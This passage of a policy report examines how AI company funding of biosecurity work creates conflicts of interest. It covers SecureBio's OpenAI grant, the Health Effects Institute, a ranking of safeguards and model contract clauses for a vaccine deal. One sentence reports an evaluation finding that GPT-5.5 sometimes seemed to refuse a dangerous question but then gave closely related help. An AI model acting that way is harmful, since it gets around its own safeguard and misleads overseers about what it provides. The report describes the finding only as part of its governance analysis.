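Industry sponsors have also tried to influence the standards for judging evidence, according to an abstract for the National Academies workshop. In AI biosecurity, that would mean paying the people who write the tests and set the thresholds. The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity grants have mostly paid for tests. There is no sign that the donors interfered with the questions, but a company could gain more from a lenient threshold than from a flattering result on one model.

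Policy advice is at least as easy to influence. A think tank can describe the risk accurately and still leave out the remedy its funder would dislike most, such as a levy or a ban on releasing certain models. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI companies' money has changed findings in biosecurity, so the concern rests on evidence from these other industries.

### Why SecureBio took the OpenAI Foundation's money

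The OpenAI Foundation's grant supports SecureBio's detection division, and another SecureBio division tests AI models, including OpenAI's. The head of the detection division has published his reasons for accepting the grant and publicly answered critics.

OpenAI first approached him in May 2025. When he shared his notes from the call, his colleagues mainly responded that OpenAI could start by not making dangerous models. He thought this was fair, but other companies were advancing quickly too, so the world would need better defences even if OpenAI stopped. He continued the talks but worried that the money might make SecureBio less willing to criticise OpenAI, and that better outside defences might give developers less reason to improve their own safeguards.

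The division head's answer to the question of independence was to separate the money and the people:

- The grant goes into its own account and can pay only for detection work. The foundation made this a condition, and SecureBio wanted it as well.
- The two divisions have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables, and nobody in detection reviews the AI team's findings before publication.
- The grant puts no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may research, publish or say.
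- The foundation asked to see SecureBio's conflict-of-interest policies, to check that they were strong enough.

He also offered a test. In April 2026, the AI team evaluated GPT-5.5 and reported that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then gave closely related help anyway. The team published this while the foundation was still deciding on the grant after months of talks.

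That is good evidence that the AI team didn't soften its findings on that occasion, but it is only one case, and a grantee chose it. He expects that any real damage would come as a slow drift towards generosity, which no single report would reveal. He has promised to speak out if anyone uses detection funding to pressure the AI team, and to resign if necessary.

The division head also pointed out a closer financial tie. OpenAI paid SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 evaluation, as AI companies usually do, and no internal barrier separates the evaluators from that money. He worries even more about access. A company decides who may test a model before release, for how long, and whether testers can turn off its safeguards. An evaluator who wants to test the next model therefore has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. He would like governments to require companies to give evaluators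 access.

On safeguards, he argued that the grant is too small to change a developer's behaviour, compared with law, reputation and conscience. The grant makes one kind of attack easier to notice but does little about the attack itself. His largest concern was that OpenAI might use the grant as political cover to escape outside pressure, even though the foundation made the gift, and he asked people not to accept that excuse.

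A critic replied that mentioning the evaluators' dependence doesn't reduce it, and that several years of funding would have been a better gesture of independence. He said that SecureBio had asked for only one year and that this might have been a mistake. The critic was right about this, because SecureBio will want a renewal while its AI team tests OpenAI's next models.

The same critic argued that taking the money gives OpenAI a licence to push biological capabilities, and that the whole AI race has come from choices that each seemed right on their own. The division head asked how refusing the grant would slow a company that the critic already thought reckless. The critic also wanted SecureBio to open every report with a warning about AI development. The division head shares the critic's view of the danger and gives more than half of his income to related causes, but he thinks readers would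 stop trusting technical reports that began with advocacy.

Neither side could show what difference the grant would make to OpenAI, but its benefit to disease detection is clearer. The division head estimated that the work would have started about six months later without money from OpenAI or its foundation. A delay of that length would matter but would not be prohibitive.

### Organisations that refuse

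METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so that they can't buy influence over the results. Refusing payment doesn't make it fully independent of these companies, because it can't test a private model without the owner's cooperation, and it has accepted free access and computing credits.

Older institutions have stricter rules. Cochrane bars companies from funding its reviews, and the British Medical Journal won't publish research that the tobacco industry paid for, according to a speaker at the National Academies workshop. Both want readers to be able to trust the evidence without checking who paid for it. NHS England stopped taking donations from gambling companies for a similar reason.

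A biosecurity group that wanted to follow them would have to decide which money to refuse. The head of SecureBio's detection work says that turning down all money connected with AI companies would have made fundraising extremely hard. He would include in that category gifts from Anthropic's employees and probably grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main funder was an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, which makes the foundation hard to avoid in this field. Refusal is most practical for evaluators and reviewers, who need far less money than a vaccine trial and whose work is worth little if nobody believes it.

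### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston has taken money from vehicle makers since 1980 to study the harm that vehicle exhaust does. A 1977 law required the companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA distrusted each other, and each side produced what Greenbaum calls "dueling, defensive science" (*Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, 2022). Greenbaum was HEI's president when he wrote this, so he was describing it as an insider.

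The EPA and the industry agreed to share the cost of one institute that neither would control. In 2000 each side was typically paying half, with 28 companies contributing to the industry's part. The work goes through these steps:

1. The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board.
2. The board appoints a research committee and a separate review committee, without asking the sponsors.
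3. The institute writes a research plan every five years, after hearing what the sponsors and others want to know.
4. The research committee chooses projects by competition.
5. The review committee, which had no part in choosing a project, examines the final report.
6. HEI publishes every result, welcome or not, together with the reviewers' commentary.

The institute takes no position on policy. Its board fears that, if it did, people would read any later result as a defence of that position.

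The Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies* bars sponsors' employees from both committees. Sponsors can comment on a draft call for proposals but can't apply for the money or help choose the winners. Researchers must declare payments above $3,000 received in the previous three years.

The hardest test of this system came from a dispute over air pollution. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found death rates 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. A larger study for the American Cancer Society, with more than 550,000 adults, found a difference of 17 percent. The EPA relied partly on these results when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Inside Climate News reports that groups allied with the fossil fuel and tobacco industries led an effort to discredit the research. Critics demanded the raw data, which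 the researchers had promised to keep confidential.

Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent check and opened their data to it. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how an expert panel chose a team from the University of Ottawa by competition. The team audited the records, repeated the original calculations and then tried many alternatives. It put the two differences at 28 percent and 18 percent, almost the same as the original figures.

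The link between fine particles and deaths weakened in alternative analyses that included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities. HEI published these results along with the main one, and its reviewers warned that no single study could prove that pollution caused the deaths.

HEI published the result even though vehicle makers didn't welcome it, since diesel engines emit fine particles. But the EPA did welcome it, having already based a rule on the two studies. Any answer would have pleased one funder and annoyed the other. HEI's independence probably depends on having funders with opposing interests as much as on its committees, because each funder would notice if the institute began to favour the other.

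### Criticism of HEI and its limits

In GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), auditors praised the quality of HEI's early research. The EPA considered at least 44 percent of it highly relevant to current decisions, so up to 56 percent may have been less relevant. The auditors wanted the EPA and HEI to talk more. Closer contact with researchers gets funders more relevant work, but it also gives them more influence over that work.

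The Health Effects Institute's (HEI's) rules still allow sponsors' employees to join visits to laboratories and review special reports when they have expertise that others lack. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* also lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and the American Petroleum Institute, which have their own interest in air pollution research.

The reanalysis did not end the dispute. Harvard Magazine's *Six Cities Study Air Pollution Revisited* (2018) describes how Congress and the EPA aggressively scrutinized the study on the grounds that it used "secret science". People who stand to lose money from a scientific finding may remain unpersuaded even after a careful check has settled the question.

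The even split between funders has also weakened. The EPA awarded HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, about $5 million a year, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that EPA grants for HEI's air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. Separate EPA contracts for energy research rose to $5.1 million, so the government still supplied just over half of HEI's income, but the institute now depends more on industry for its original work.

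An AI version of HEI would need funders who want different answers. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab combines public and company support, but the government hopes both the laboratory and the AI industry will succeed, so it may resist the companies less than the EPA resisted car makers. A health agency that would have to treat the victims of an attack might be a better counterweight. The research committee would also need to be equally free to fund work that doesn't use AI.

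### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks six safeguards from weakest to strongest, according to how much influence each takes away from a company.

| Safeguard | What the company loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Secrecy | Readers don't know how to adjust for the conflict |
| Recusal | A role for its grantees in particular decisions | Few experts have no ties |
| Donor caps | The power to ruin an organisation by leaving | Several donors may want the same thing |
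| Blind pooling | The ability to reward or punish a researcher | Companies may stop giving |
| Independent commissioning | The choice of questions, researchers and reviewers | The company can still stop paying |
| Public control | The choice of whether to pay | Politicians gain influence instead |

Disclosure is the most common remedy, but it is often disappointing. Sunita Sah, who studies its effects at Cornell University, told the National Academies workshop that people tend to ignore a disclosure or adjust for it erratically, because they don't know how much the conflict has distorted the advice. Busy readers can even take it as a sign of expertise. An AI company's interest could bias advice in either direction, which makes adjusting even harder. People who disclose a conflict may also feel they have done their duty. Glantz (2023), in *National Academies of Science Engineering and Medicine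 publishes informative report*, complains that the workshop's report never explains how regulators should treat studies that industry submits.

Disclosure is still necessary, since the other safeguards depend on knowing who paid. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a test of AI models, and could see most of its questions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote those questions learned this only after OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Sah found that disclosure works best when people turn the money down because they would have to disclose it.

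Recusal goes further by keeping people with conflicts out of a decision. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which judges whether substances cause cancer, invites experts with conflicts to answer questions but doesn't let them write or vote on its conclusions. This would suit AI biosecurity, where an official may need to hear from the few people who have tested a model. The agency also counts grants to other people in an expert's organisation as a conflict. By that standard, SecureBio's AI team would have a conflict when judging OpenAI's models, even though SecureBio separates its divisions.

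Companies have tried to get around the agency's rules by sponsoring conferences for its chosen experts shortly before a meeting, and somebody once offered to hide a fee in a travel payment. The agency therefore asks a medical journal to check the experts' declarations independently.

A cap limits how much of an organisation's income can come from one donor. An organisation that gets 60 percent of its budget from OpenAI might have to close if OpenAI left, but one that gets 10 percent could survive by cutting a few posts. The cap should also apply to the combined share from all AI companies. Otherwise, five developers could each supply 20 percent and meet the limit for a single donor while together funding the whole budget, and all five might object to the same finding.

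With blind pooling, companies pay into a common fund and researchers aren't told whose money they receive. One hospital tried this but then revealed the donor and required a thank-you letter. Bero has worked at two institutions that tried pooling, and companies withdrew from both schemes, presumably because they could no longer get recognition or influence. There are so few large AI developers that researchers could easily guess who had paid. Pooling would still help, because no single company could reward a particular grantee.

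Under independent commissioning, someone other than the funder chooses the work, as at HEI, and a company can agree to this voluntarily. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a research fund that Britain's AI Security Institute created. OpenAI has less say over the projects than it would if it made the grants directly. But the institute also tests OpenAI's models, so it would be wise to keep the institute's testers out of fundraising.

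Under public control, a legislature makes the companies pay and public bodies spend the money, as with Britain's gambling levy. Publicly funded trials of convalescent plasma, which is blood plasma from people who had recovered from COVID-19, show the advantage of this arrangement for countermeasures. Researchers published their results even though the treatment failed in many of the trials, and doctors' guidelines changed quickly despite political pressure to keep using the plasma.

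Public money also brings conflicts of interest. CleanTechnica's *How EPA Cuts Will Affect US Lives for Generations to Come* (2026) reports that only 124 researchers remain at the EPA's research office, one of HEI's sponsors, after the agency laid off, reassigned or pressed into retirement more than 1,500 experts. An internal memo required one office's future research to "align with agency and administration priorities". Governments that want a fast-growing AI industry could put similar pressure on a biosecurity laboratory. Compulsory funding is therefore safest when an independent committee chooses the projects, so that neither the companies nor ministers alone can direct the money.

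## Writing the agreement and comparing it with public funding

An AI company and a vaccine developer can write many of these safeguards into a contract. In the invented deal used here, an AI company offers a small nonprofit developer $100 million in cash and $50 million in credits over five years for a Marburg virus vaccine. The clauses appear in roughly the order negotiators would reach them. The sample wording is simplified, and a lawyer would have to adapt it.

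### Purpose and eligible products

- Weak: The company will support the developer's work on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.
- Strong: The developer may spend the money only on a Marburg vaccine that meets the attached product standard, up to the end of phase 2. An independent committee must approve any other use.

Under the weak wording, the developer could spend all the money on screening software without breaking the agreement. The product standard matters because a vaccine that does well in a trial can still be useless in a rural clinic without a freezer. CEPI's *Equitable Access Framework* (2023) describes agreeing with the World Health Organization and NIH on such standards for the number of doses, storage conditions and shelf life.

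The committee needs the power to approve changes because most candidates fail. If the first one fails in animal tests, the remaining money should go to another Marburg candidate rather than back to the company.

### Cash schedule and the value of credits

- Weak: The company will provide support worth up to $150 million over five years.
- Strong: The company will pay $20 million in cash every January for five years, subject only to the agreed stage reviews. Credits are extra, and the developer may exchange unused ones for cash at 30 cents per dollar of list price.

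The phrase "up to" would let the company pay almost nothing, and the weak wording would also let it pay mostly in credits. The exchange right protects a developer that can't use all its credits. If $20 million in credits were left over, the developer would receive $6 million for animal studies or staff. A company that spends 30 cents to provide each dollar of credits would spend no more on this exchange than if the developer had used them.

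The company should report the list price of the credits and how much of the developer's planned spending they replaced. An auditor can check the amount replaced against a budget the developer wrote before it knew about the gift.

CEPI reviews its projects at each stage and can stop one if it finds, for example, that the vaccine will cost too much to make or won't survive in a hot climate. Between reviews, payments should arrive on fixed dates. If every payment depended on a scientific result, a small developer could run out of money for salaries before reaching one.

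### Protection if the donor's finances fail

- Weak: Payments depend on the company's financial position each year.
- Strong: Before a trial enrols its first volunteer, the company will deposit the full cost of that trial with an independent trustee, who may release the money only for the trial.

The deposit keeps a trial from being left half-finished if the company goes bankrupt. A promise to pay would then be worth little, because the developer would have to claim the money alongside the company's other creditors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund, which had backed pandemic preparedness, could not honour many of its promised grants. The bankruptcy managers also tried to recover some money FTX had already paid out.

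Money in a properly designed trust is much safer, although a court may still take back a gift that a company made when it was already insolvent. An early deposit is therefore better than one made when the company is in financial trouble. The company gives up the use of its cash sooner, but interest on the deposit can pay for part of the trial.

### Patents and data

- Weak: Each side will own what it creates and will negotiate licences in good faith.
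- Strong: The developer owns the vaccine. If it stops work for six months or can't supply an outbreak, a named nonprofit receives a free licence to the patents, data and materials needed to continue. The AI company gains no rights over designs made with its model and may not train on the developer's data.

Without a licence of this kind, a developer can abandon a vaccine and still prevent anyone else from finishing it. According to *Pandemic Agreement Must Include Levers to Redirect Pharmaceutical Industry Behaviour During Pandemics*, some companies that received public funding for COVID-19 products kept exclusive ownership after they abandoned development.

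CEPI's version of this protection, the public health licence, gives it "step-in rights" to have someone else continue the work. Large drug companies resist these rights, particularly for platforms they also use for other products. The rights are also hard to use if nobody has money for the next stage, so some newer CEPI agreements add a first right to fund further work.

Small differences in wording can weaken such a licence. The O'Neill Institute's *Equitable Access Review of CEPI's Chikungunya Partnership Agreements* (2025) examined four contracts for vaccines against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. One contract appeared to let the developer ask a court to block CEPI from using its licence, which could delay production during an outbreak. The reviewers also suggested securing rights to data from before the contract began. A replacement developer without those data might have to repeat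 the early animal studies.

### Price and allocation: CEPI's experience

CEPI has spent years arguing over how strict its terms on price and access should be. Under its original policy, CEPI and each developer had to agree beforehand on how to calculate production costs, and prices had to be as low as possible in places an outbreak might affect. Several experienced vaccine makers said they could not work with CEPI on those terms. In December 2018, CEPI's board replaced the policy with a broad statement of principles and left the details to each contract.

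Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which had helped write the original policy and had sat on CEPI's interim board, objected. Its *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019) called the new policy "vague, toothless and weak" and said it no longer guaranteed an affordable price. A separate MSF briefing (2019) said the policy also undermined CEPI's earlier commitments on transparency and intellectual property. Ellen 't Hoen, a lawyer who campaigns for access to medicines, argued in Devex's *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens* that an organisation working in the public interest has to disclose its terms.

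In *You can't beat epidemics without equitable access to vaccines*, CEPI defended the change, saying it needed enough flexibility to work with private companies, which have the expertise and factories. It also set up a board committee to review the access terms of every funding agreement, and by March 2020 MSF was cautiously optimistic. But according to Public Citizen's *Covax's Choices* (2020), the committee's own members had asked CEPI in January 2020 to be clearer about how it would apply the policy "in a way that has teeth".

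CEPI's 2023 framework describes much firmer terms, though CEPI still negotiates them case by case:

- CEPI increasingly tries to cap the price for low- and middle-income countries at production cost plus a fixed percentage, and to obtain the right to audit that cost.
- CEPI and Gavi pay no more than the lowest price that the developer charges any buyer in those countries.
- After a successful phase 2 trial, the developer keeps a reserve, typically of 100,000 to 200,000 doses. One developer agreed to release 100,000 doses in an affected area within eight weeks of evidence that the vaccine worked.

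The audit prevents a developer from inflating its costs. With a 20 percent margin, a dose that costs $5 to make would sell for $6, but a developer that claimed a cost of $10 could charge $12.

The O'Neill reviewers, whom CEPI had commissioned, thought the chikungunya contracts fitted its access policy well. They praised CEPI's share of revenue from rich countries and a rolling reserve, in which the manufacturer sells and replaces older doses so that fewer expire. They also found that the contracts defined an outbreak in different ways and that only one mentioned access for health workers. The differing definitions matter less because CEPI can also call for doses when it decides the need to prepare has increased.

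How much a funder can demand depends on what it controls. *The 30-year evolution of oral cholera vaccines* describes a licence from the International Vaccine Institute, a nonprofit that held the know-how for a cholera vaccine, which required the Korean manufacturer EuBiologics to be able to make up to 6 million doses a year and to charge between $1 and $2 a dose. CEPI was in a weaker position during COVID-19. It had to compete with governments that wanted their own deals with manufacturers, according to *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships of Equitable*.

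For the Marburg vaccine, the two wordings might be:

- Weak: During an international emergency, the developer will charge no more than production cost plus 20 percent.
- Strong: The developer will never charge low- and middle-income countries more than audited production cost plus 20 percent. It will keep 100,000 doses in reserve and release them within 14 days of a request from the World Health Organization, an affected government or the independent committee, which will allocate them by medical need.

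The weak version resembles a term in a World Health Organization programme that helps manufacturers in poorer countries make mRNA vaccines. *‘Our project, your problem?’* criticises the programme for capping prices only for products aimed at a declared international emergency. Marburg outbreaks are usually small, so such a cap might never apply.

MSF was right that nobody can hold a funder to a general principle, but CEPI also had reason to fear that one strict policy would drive away capable manufacturers. An AI company could insist on a price cap, a dose reserve and published terms, and let the developer negotiate the rest. A small developer that needs $100 million will probably accept this, but a multinational drug company may refuse.

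### Dangerous information and publication

Some findings, such as a method that makes a virus resist a vaccine, could help an attacker. The agreement needs a way to keep these secret without hiding results that embarrass the company.

- Weak: The parties will share findings where doing so creates no information hazard.
- Strong: Three reviewers whom the company neither chooses nor pays will decide within 30 days which technical details to withhold. They will report each decision to the government's health security agency. Harm to the company's reputation or sales is not a reason to withhold anything.

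In its June 2026 action plan, OpenAI promises to publish high-level findings where doing so does not create information hazards, which are risks that true information will help someone cause harm. The aim is sensible, but a contract with the same wording would not settle who decides whether publishing a finding is hazardous. Any review for these hazards should also cover what scientists type into the company's model, since it could reveal a weakness in a vaccine to anyone who can read the records.

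A separate clause should cover ordinary scientific results:

- Weak: The developer may publish with the company's consent.
- Strong: The developer will register each trial before it starts and publish the results, including failures, within a year of its end. The company may comment for 30 days but can't prevent publication. The parties will also publish this agreement, leaving out only genuine trade secrets.

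A weak consent clause allowed a drug company to hold back the Synthroid study. CEPI requires its developers to register trials and publish in open-access journals. It also favours publishing the main terms of deals, because countries would have negotiated better during COVID-19 if they had known how many doses each manufacturer was selling and to whom. Secrecy clauses in COVID-19 contracts also hid unequal prices between countries for some time. Public Citizen and other groups have asked CEPI to publish the terms of its own agreements.

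### Exit

- Weak: Either side may leave with 30 days' notice.
- Strong: The company may leave only between stages, with a year's notice, and must pay for any trial that has begun. It may suspend access to its model immediately for safety reasons, but must then pay for a replacement service. Independent monitors may stop a trial if the vaccine is unsafe or clearly isn't working.

If a company could leave within 30 days, it could abandon volunteers who had received an experimental vaccine and needed months of medical follow-up. It could also threaten to leave whenever the developer criticised it. The exception for model access is reasonable because a company that discovers misuse has to act quickly. Making the company pay for a replacement removes any financial reason to invent a safety concern.

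### Liability and the PREP Act

No private contract can give a vaccine's maker immunity from lawsuits over side effects. In the United States, that immunity comes from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act (*Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 247d–6d* of the U.S. Code). The act covers donated products as well as purchased ones, so private funding doesn't rule out immunity. But the immunity applies only if the health secretary has issued a declaration that covers the product.

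The declaration must specify the disease, period, people and places it covers. The secretary can also limit the declaration to products that people obtain in a particular way. The FDA must have approved the product, authorised its emergency use or allowed researchers to test it in people, except for some products against officially identified threats. No court can review the secretary's decision, so a developer can't sue to obtain a declaration.

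A declaration can be very narrow. In May 2026, an outbreak of Andes virus on a cruise ship had caused eight confirmed or suspected cases and three deaths by the time the US government brought 18 passengers home. The declaration for this outbreak, in the Federal Register (2026), protected only voluntary use under an FDA-supervised research application. It lasted until 18 July, with one more month for winding up. QOSHE's *Kennedy faces anti-vax anger over hantavirus treatment legal protections* (2026) reports that it covered the makers and distributors of favipiravir, an experimental antiviral, and that some activists in the health secretary's political movement objected even to this limited protection.

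The COVID-19 declaration lasts much longer, through 2029, but it is also limited. According to the American Hospital Association's *Certain PREP Act liability protections for COVID-19 countermeasures extended through 2029*, it covers activities under a federal agreement and some vaccination and testing by pharmacy staff. A company that paid for COVID-19 vaccines and distributed them through its own clinics might therefore have no liability protection.

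According to ASPR's *Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act*, a PREP Act declaration doesn't depend on other emergency declarations. The FDA could therefore authorise a vaccine for emergency use while its maker had no immunity from liability.

The agreement should specify who will request a declaration and when. The health secretary can issue one before an outbreak if there is a credible risk of an emergency, so the developer could request one as soon as human trials begin. The developer could also offer doses to the Strategic National Stockpile. Doses that enter the stockpile while a declaration is in force remain covered when the government releases them, even years later. The developer should not have to supply doses outside a trial until it has this protection or an equivalent.

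The law's definition of a manufacturer includes suppliers of services and research tools used to design a countermeasure. An AI company whose model helped design the vaccine would therefore probably be immune from claims over the vaccine's side effects. It would have no immunity from claims that its model helped an attacker.

Injured patients can sue only for wilful misconduct, which is very difficult to prove. They must show, among other things, that the maker acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose. The government's compensation fund pays only after Congress has funded it, so an AI company could help by promising to cover the medical costs of people the vaccine injures.

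### Checking what the money delivers

An auditor can follow the money through four amounts: what the company pledged, what it committed in a signed contract, what it paid and what the developer spent. Suppose a company pledges $100 million and signs a contract for $80 million in five equal yearly payments. Three years later it has paid $48 million, and the developer has spent $30 million.

The company never put $20 million of its pledge into a contract, which is the most serious gap. Another $32 million isn't due yet. The developer also has $18 million in the bank, perhaps because it can't hire enough staff or a trial is waiting for an outbreak. Credits need a separate account because adding them to the cash would hide these gaps.

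Additionality is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the money. One method compares projects that narrowly won funding with projects that narrowly missed it. If eight of ten narrow winners start a human trial within three years, and three of ten narrow losers do so with other money, the funding probably caused about five of the eight trials. This estimate is rough because there are so few projects and because the losers may have been slightly worse to begin with.

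The auditor should also look at public budgets. If a company gives $100 million and the government responds by cutting $60 million from the same work, the gift has added only $40 million. Money can also count as additional if it makes a project start sooner than it would have otherwise.

For products, the auditor should record how many candidates enter and complete each trial stage, and why the others stopped. Counting only the number of trials would reward a developer for pushing weak candidates forward, so independent reviewers should treat a quick, well-documented decision to stop as a good result.

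The last check is how many doses the developer can deliver within a stated time, such as 100,000 in eight weeks. An unannounced drill can test this, but the auditor should count only finished doses that a regulator would allow doctors to use. Recording the date of the first vaccination is also useful, because in the Bundibugyo outbreak the Oxford vaccine was in vials more than four months before the efficacy trial used it.

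### How the funding methods compare

The table compares six ways to fund countermeasures. Independence here means independence from AI companies.

| Method | Speed | Scale | Durability | Independence | Public accountability | Ability to deliver doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Grants | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Credits | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | Very low |
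| Pooled purchase commitments | Low | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Levies | Low | High | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Direct public programmes | Medium | High | Medium | High | High | High |

Equity rates low on durability even though investors can't take their money back. A seed round may last only a year or two, and the start-up can then switch to a more profitable product.

Grant funding could be very large if it came from Anthropic's fund, but the company has not promised any of that money to countermeasures, so grants get a medium rating for scale. Their rating for independence depends on the contract, and should be high if the grant goes through a committee like the Health Effects Institute's and low if the donor picks the project.

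Purchase commitments are slow because many parties have to agree on the terms. The pneumococcal donors took about three years to go from their announcement to the first supply deals. The high rating for durability holds only if a trustee already has the money, and the high rating for delivering doses holds only if a product is nearly ready.

Writing a levy into law does not guarantee that it will be more durable than a yearly budget. Congress, for example, let the Superfund taxes lapse for more than 25 years. A levy also only raises money, so a public body still has to run the trials and buy the doses.

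Direct public programmes can be very fast in an emergency, as Operation Warp Speed was, but funding through ordinary budgets takes much longer. Public programmes are also less durable than they look. In May 2025, HHS cancelled a bird flu vaccine award it had made four months earlier. A reader who worries more about politicians than about AI companies would give these programmes a lower score for independence.

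Public funding rates high for accountability because legislators and auditors can question officials about public money, but this oversight doesn't guarantee good terms. Public Citizen and other campaigners complain that governments gave companies billions for COVID-19 products with too few conditions on price or access. CEPI has urged negotiators of the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement to require such conditions for publicly funded research.

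### A combined design

No method in the table is both fast and good at delivering doses, so combining them makes sense. In the design below, AI companies pay for early candidates through an independent fund, and a government pays for late trials and buys the successful vaccines. The costs and success rates are illustrative. A third of the candidates succeed in early development and half of those succeed in late trials, so one in six succeeds overall.

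| Stage | Who pays | Calculation | Cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early development, years 1 to 5 | AI companies | 12 candidates at $50 million | $600 million | 4 promising vaccines |
| Late trials, years 6 to 8 | Government | 4 trials at $250 million | $1 billion | 2 licensed vaccines |
| First stockpile, year 9 | Government | 2 vaccines, 10 million doses each at $20 | $400 million | 20 million doses |
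| Total | | | $2 billion | |

For five years, the companies would pay $120 million a year, about 0.1 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at the latest annual rate. The government would pay 70 percent of the total. If the doses last five years, the government would also have to spend an average of $80 million a year to replace them.

Suppose the companies withdraw after two years, having paid $240 million. If the fund had spread the money evenly, each of the 12 candidates would have received $20 million of the $50 million it needed. None would be ready for a late trial, so the government would have no candidate to test with its $1 billion for late trials.

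The fund could avoid this by paying for candidates in batches and setting aside the full cost of each one at the start. With $240 million, it could finish four candidates and have $40 million left. On average, those four would lead to 1.3 promising vaccines and 0.7 licensed ones, which is a poor result but much better than 12 unfinished projects.

If the government withdraws after year 5, the companies will have spent $600 million on four promising vaccines that nobody is willing to test further or buy. They could pay the remaining $1.4 billion themselves, but they still couldn't license a vaccine or protect its maker from lawsuits. The early work would still have some value, because researchers could start a trial sooner if one of the four diseases caused an outbreak.

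The government should therefore commit its share before the companies begin. Congress did something similar in 2003, when it set aside about $5.6 billion for Project BioShield to spend over ten years, although later Congresses moved a large part of it to other purposes. A purchase contract with a manufacturer would be harder to undo than a budget line, since the government would owe compensation for breaking it.

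The government could also stay in the scheme but cut its own spending on early research by $600 million because the companies were now paying for it. Total spending would then be no higher than before. To discourage this, the agreement could set a minimum public research budget. If the budget fell below that minimum, the companies would still have to pay, but their money would go to CEPI.
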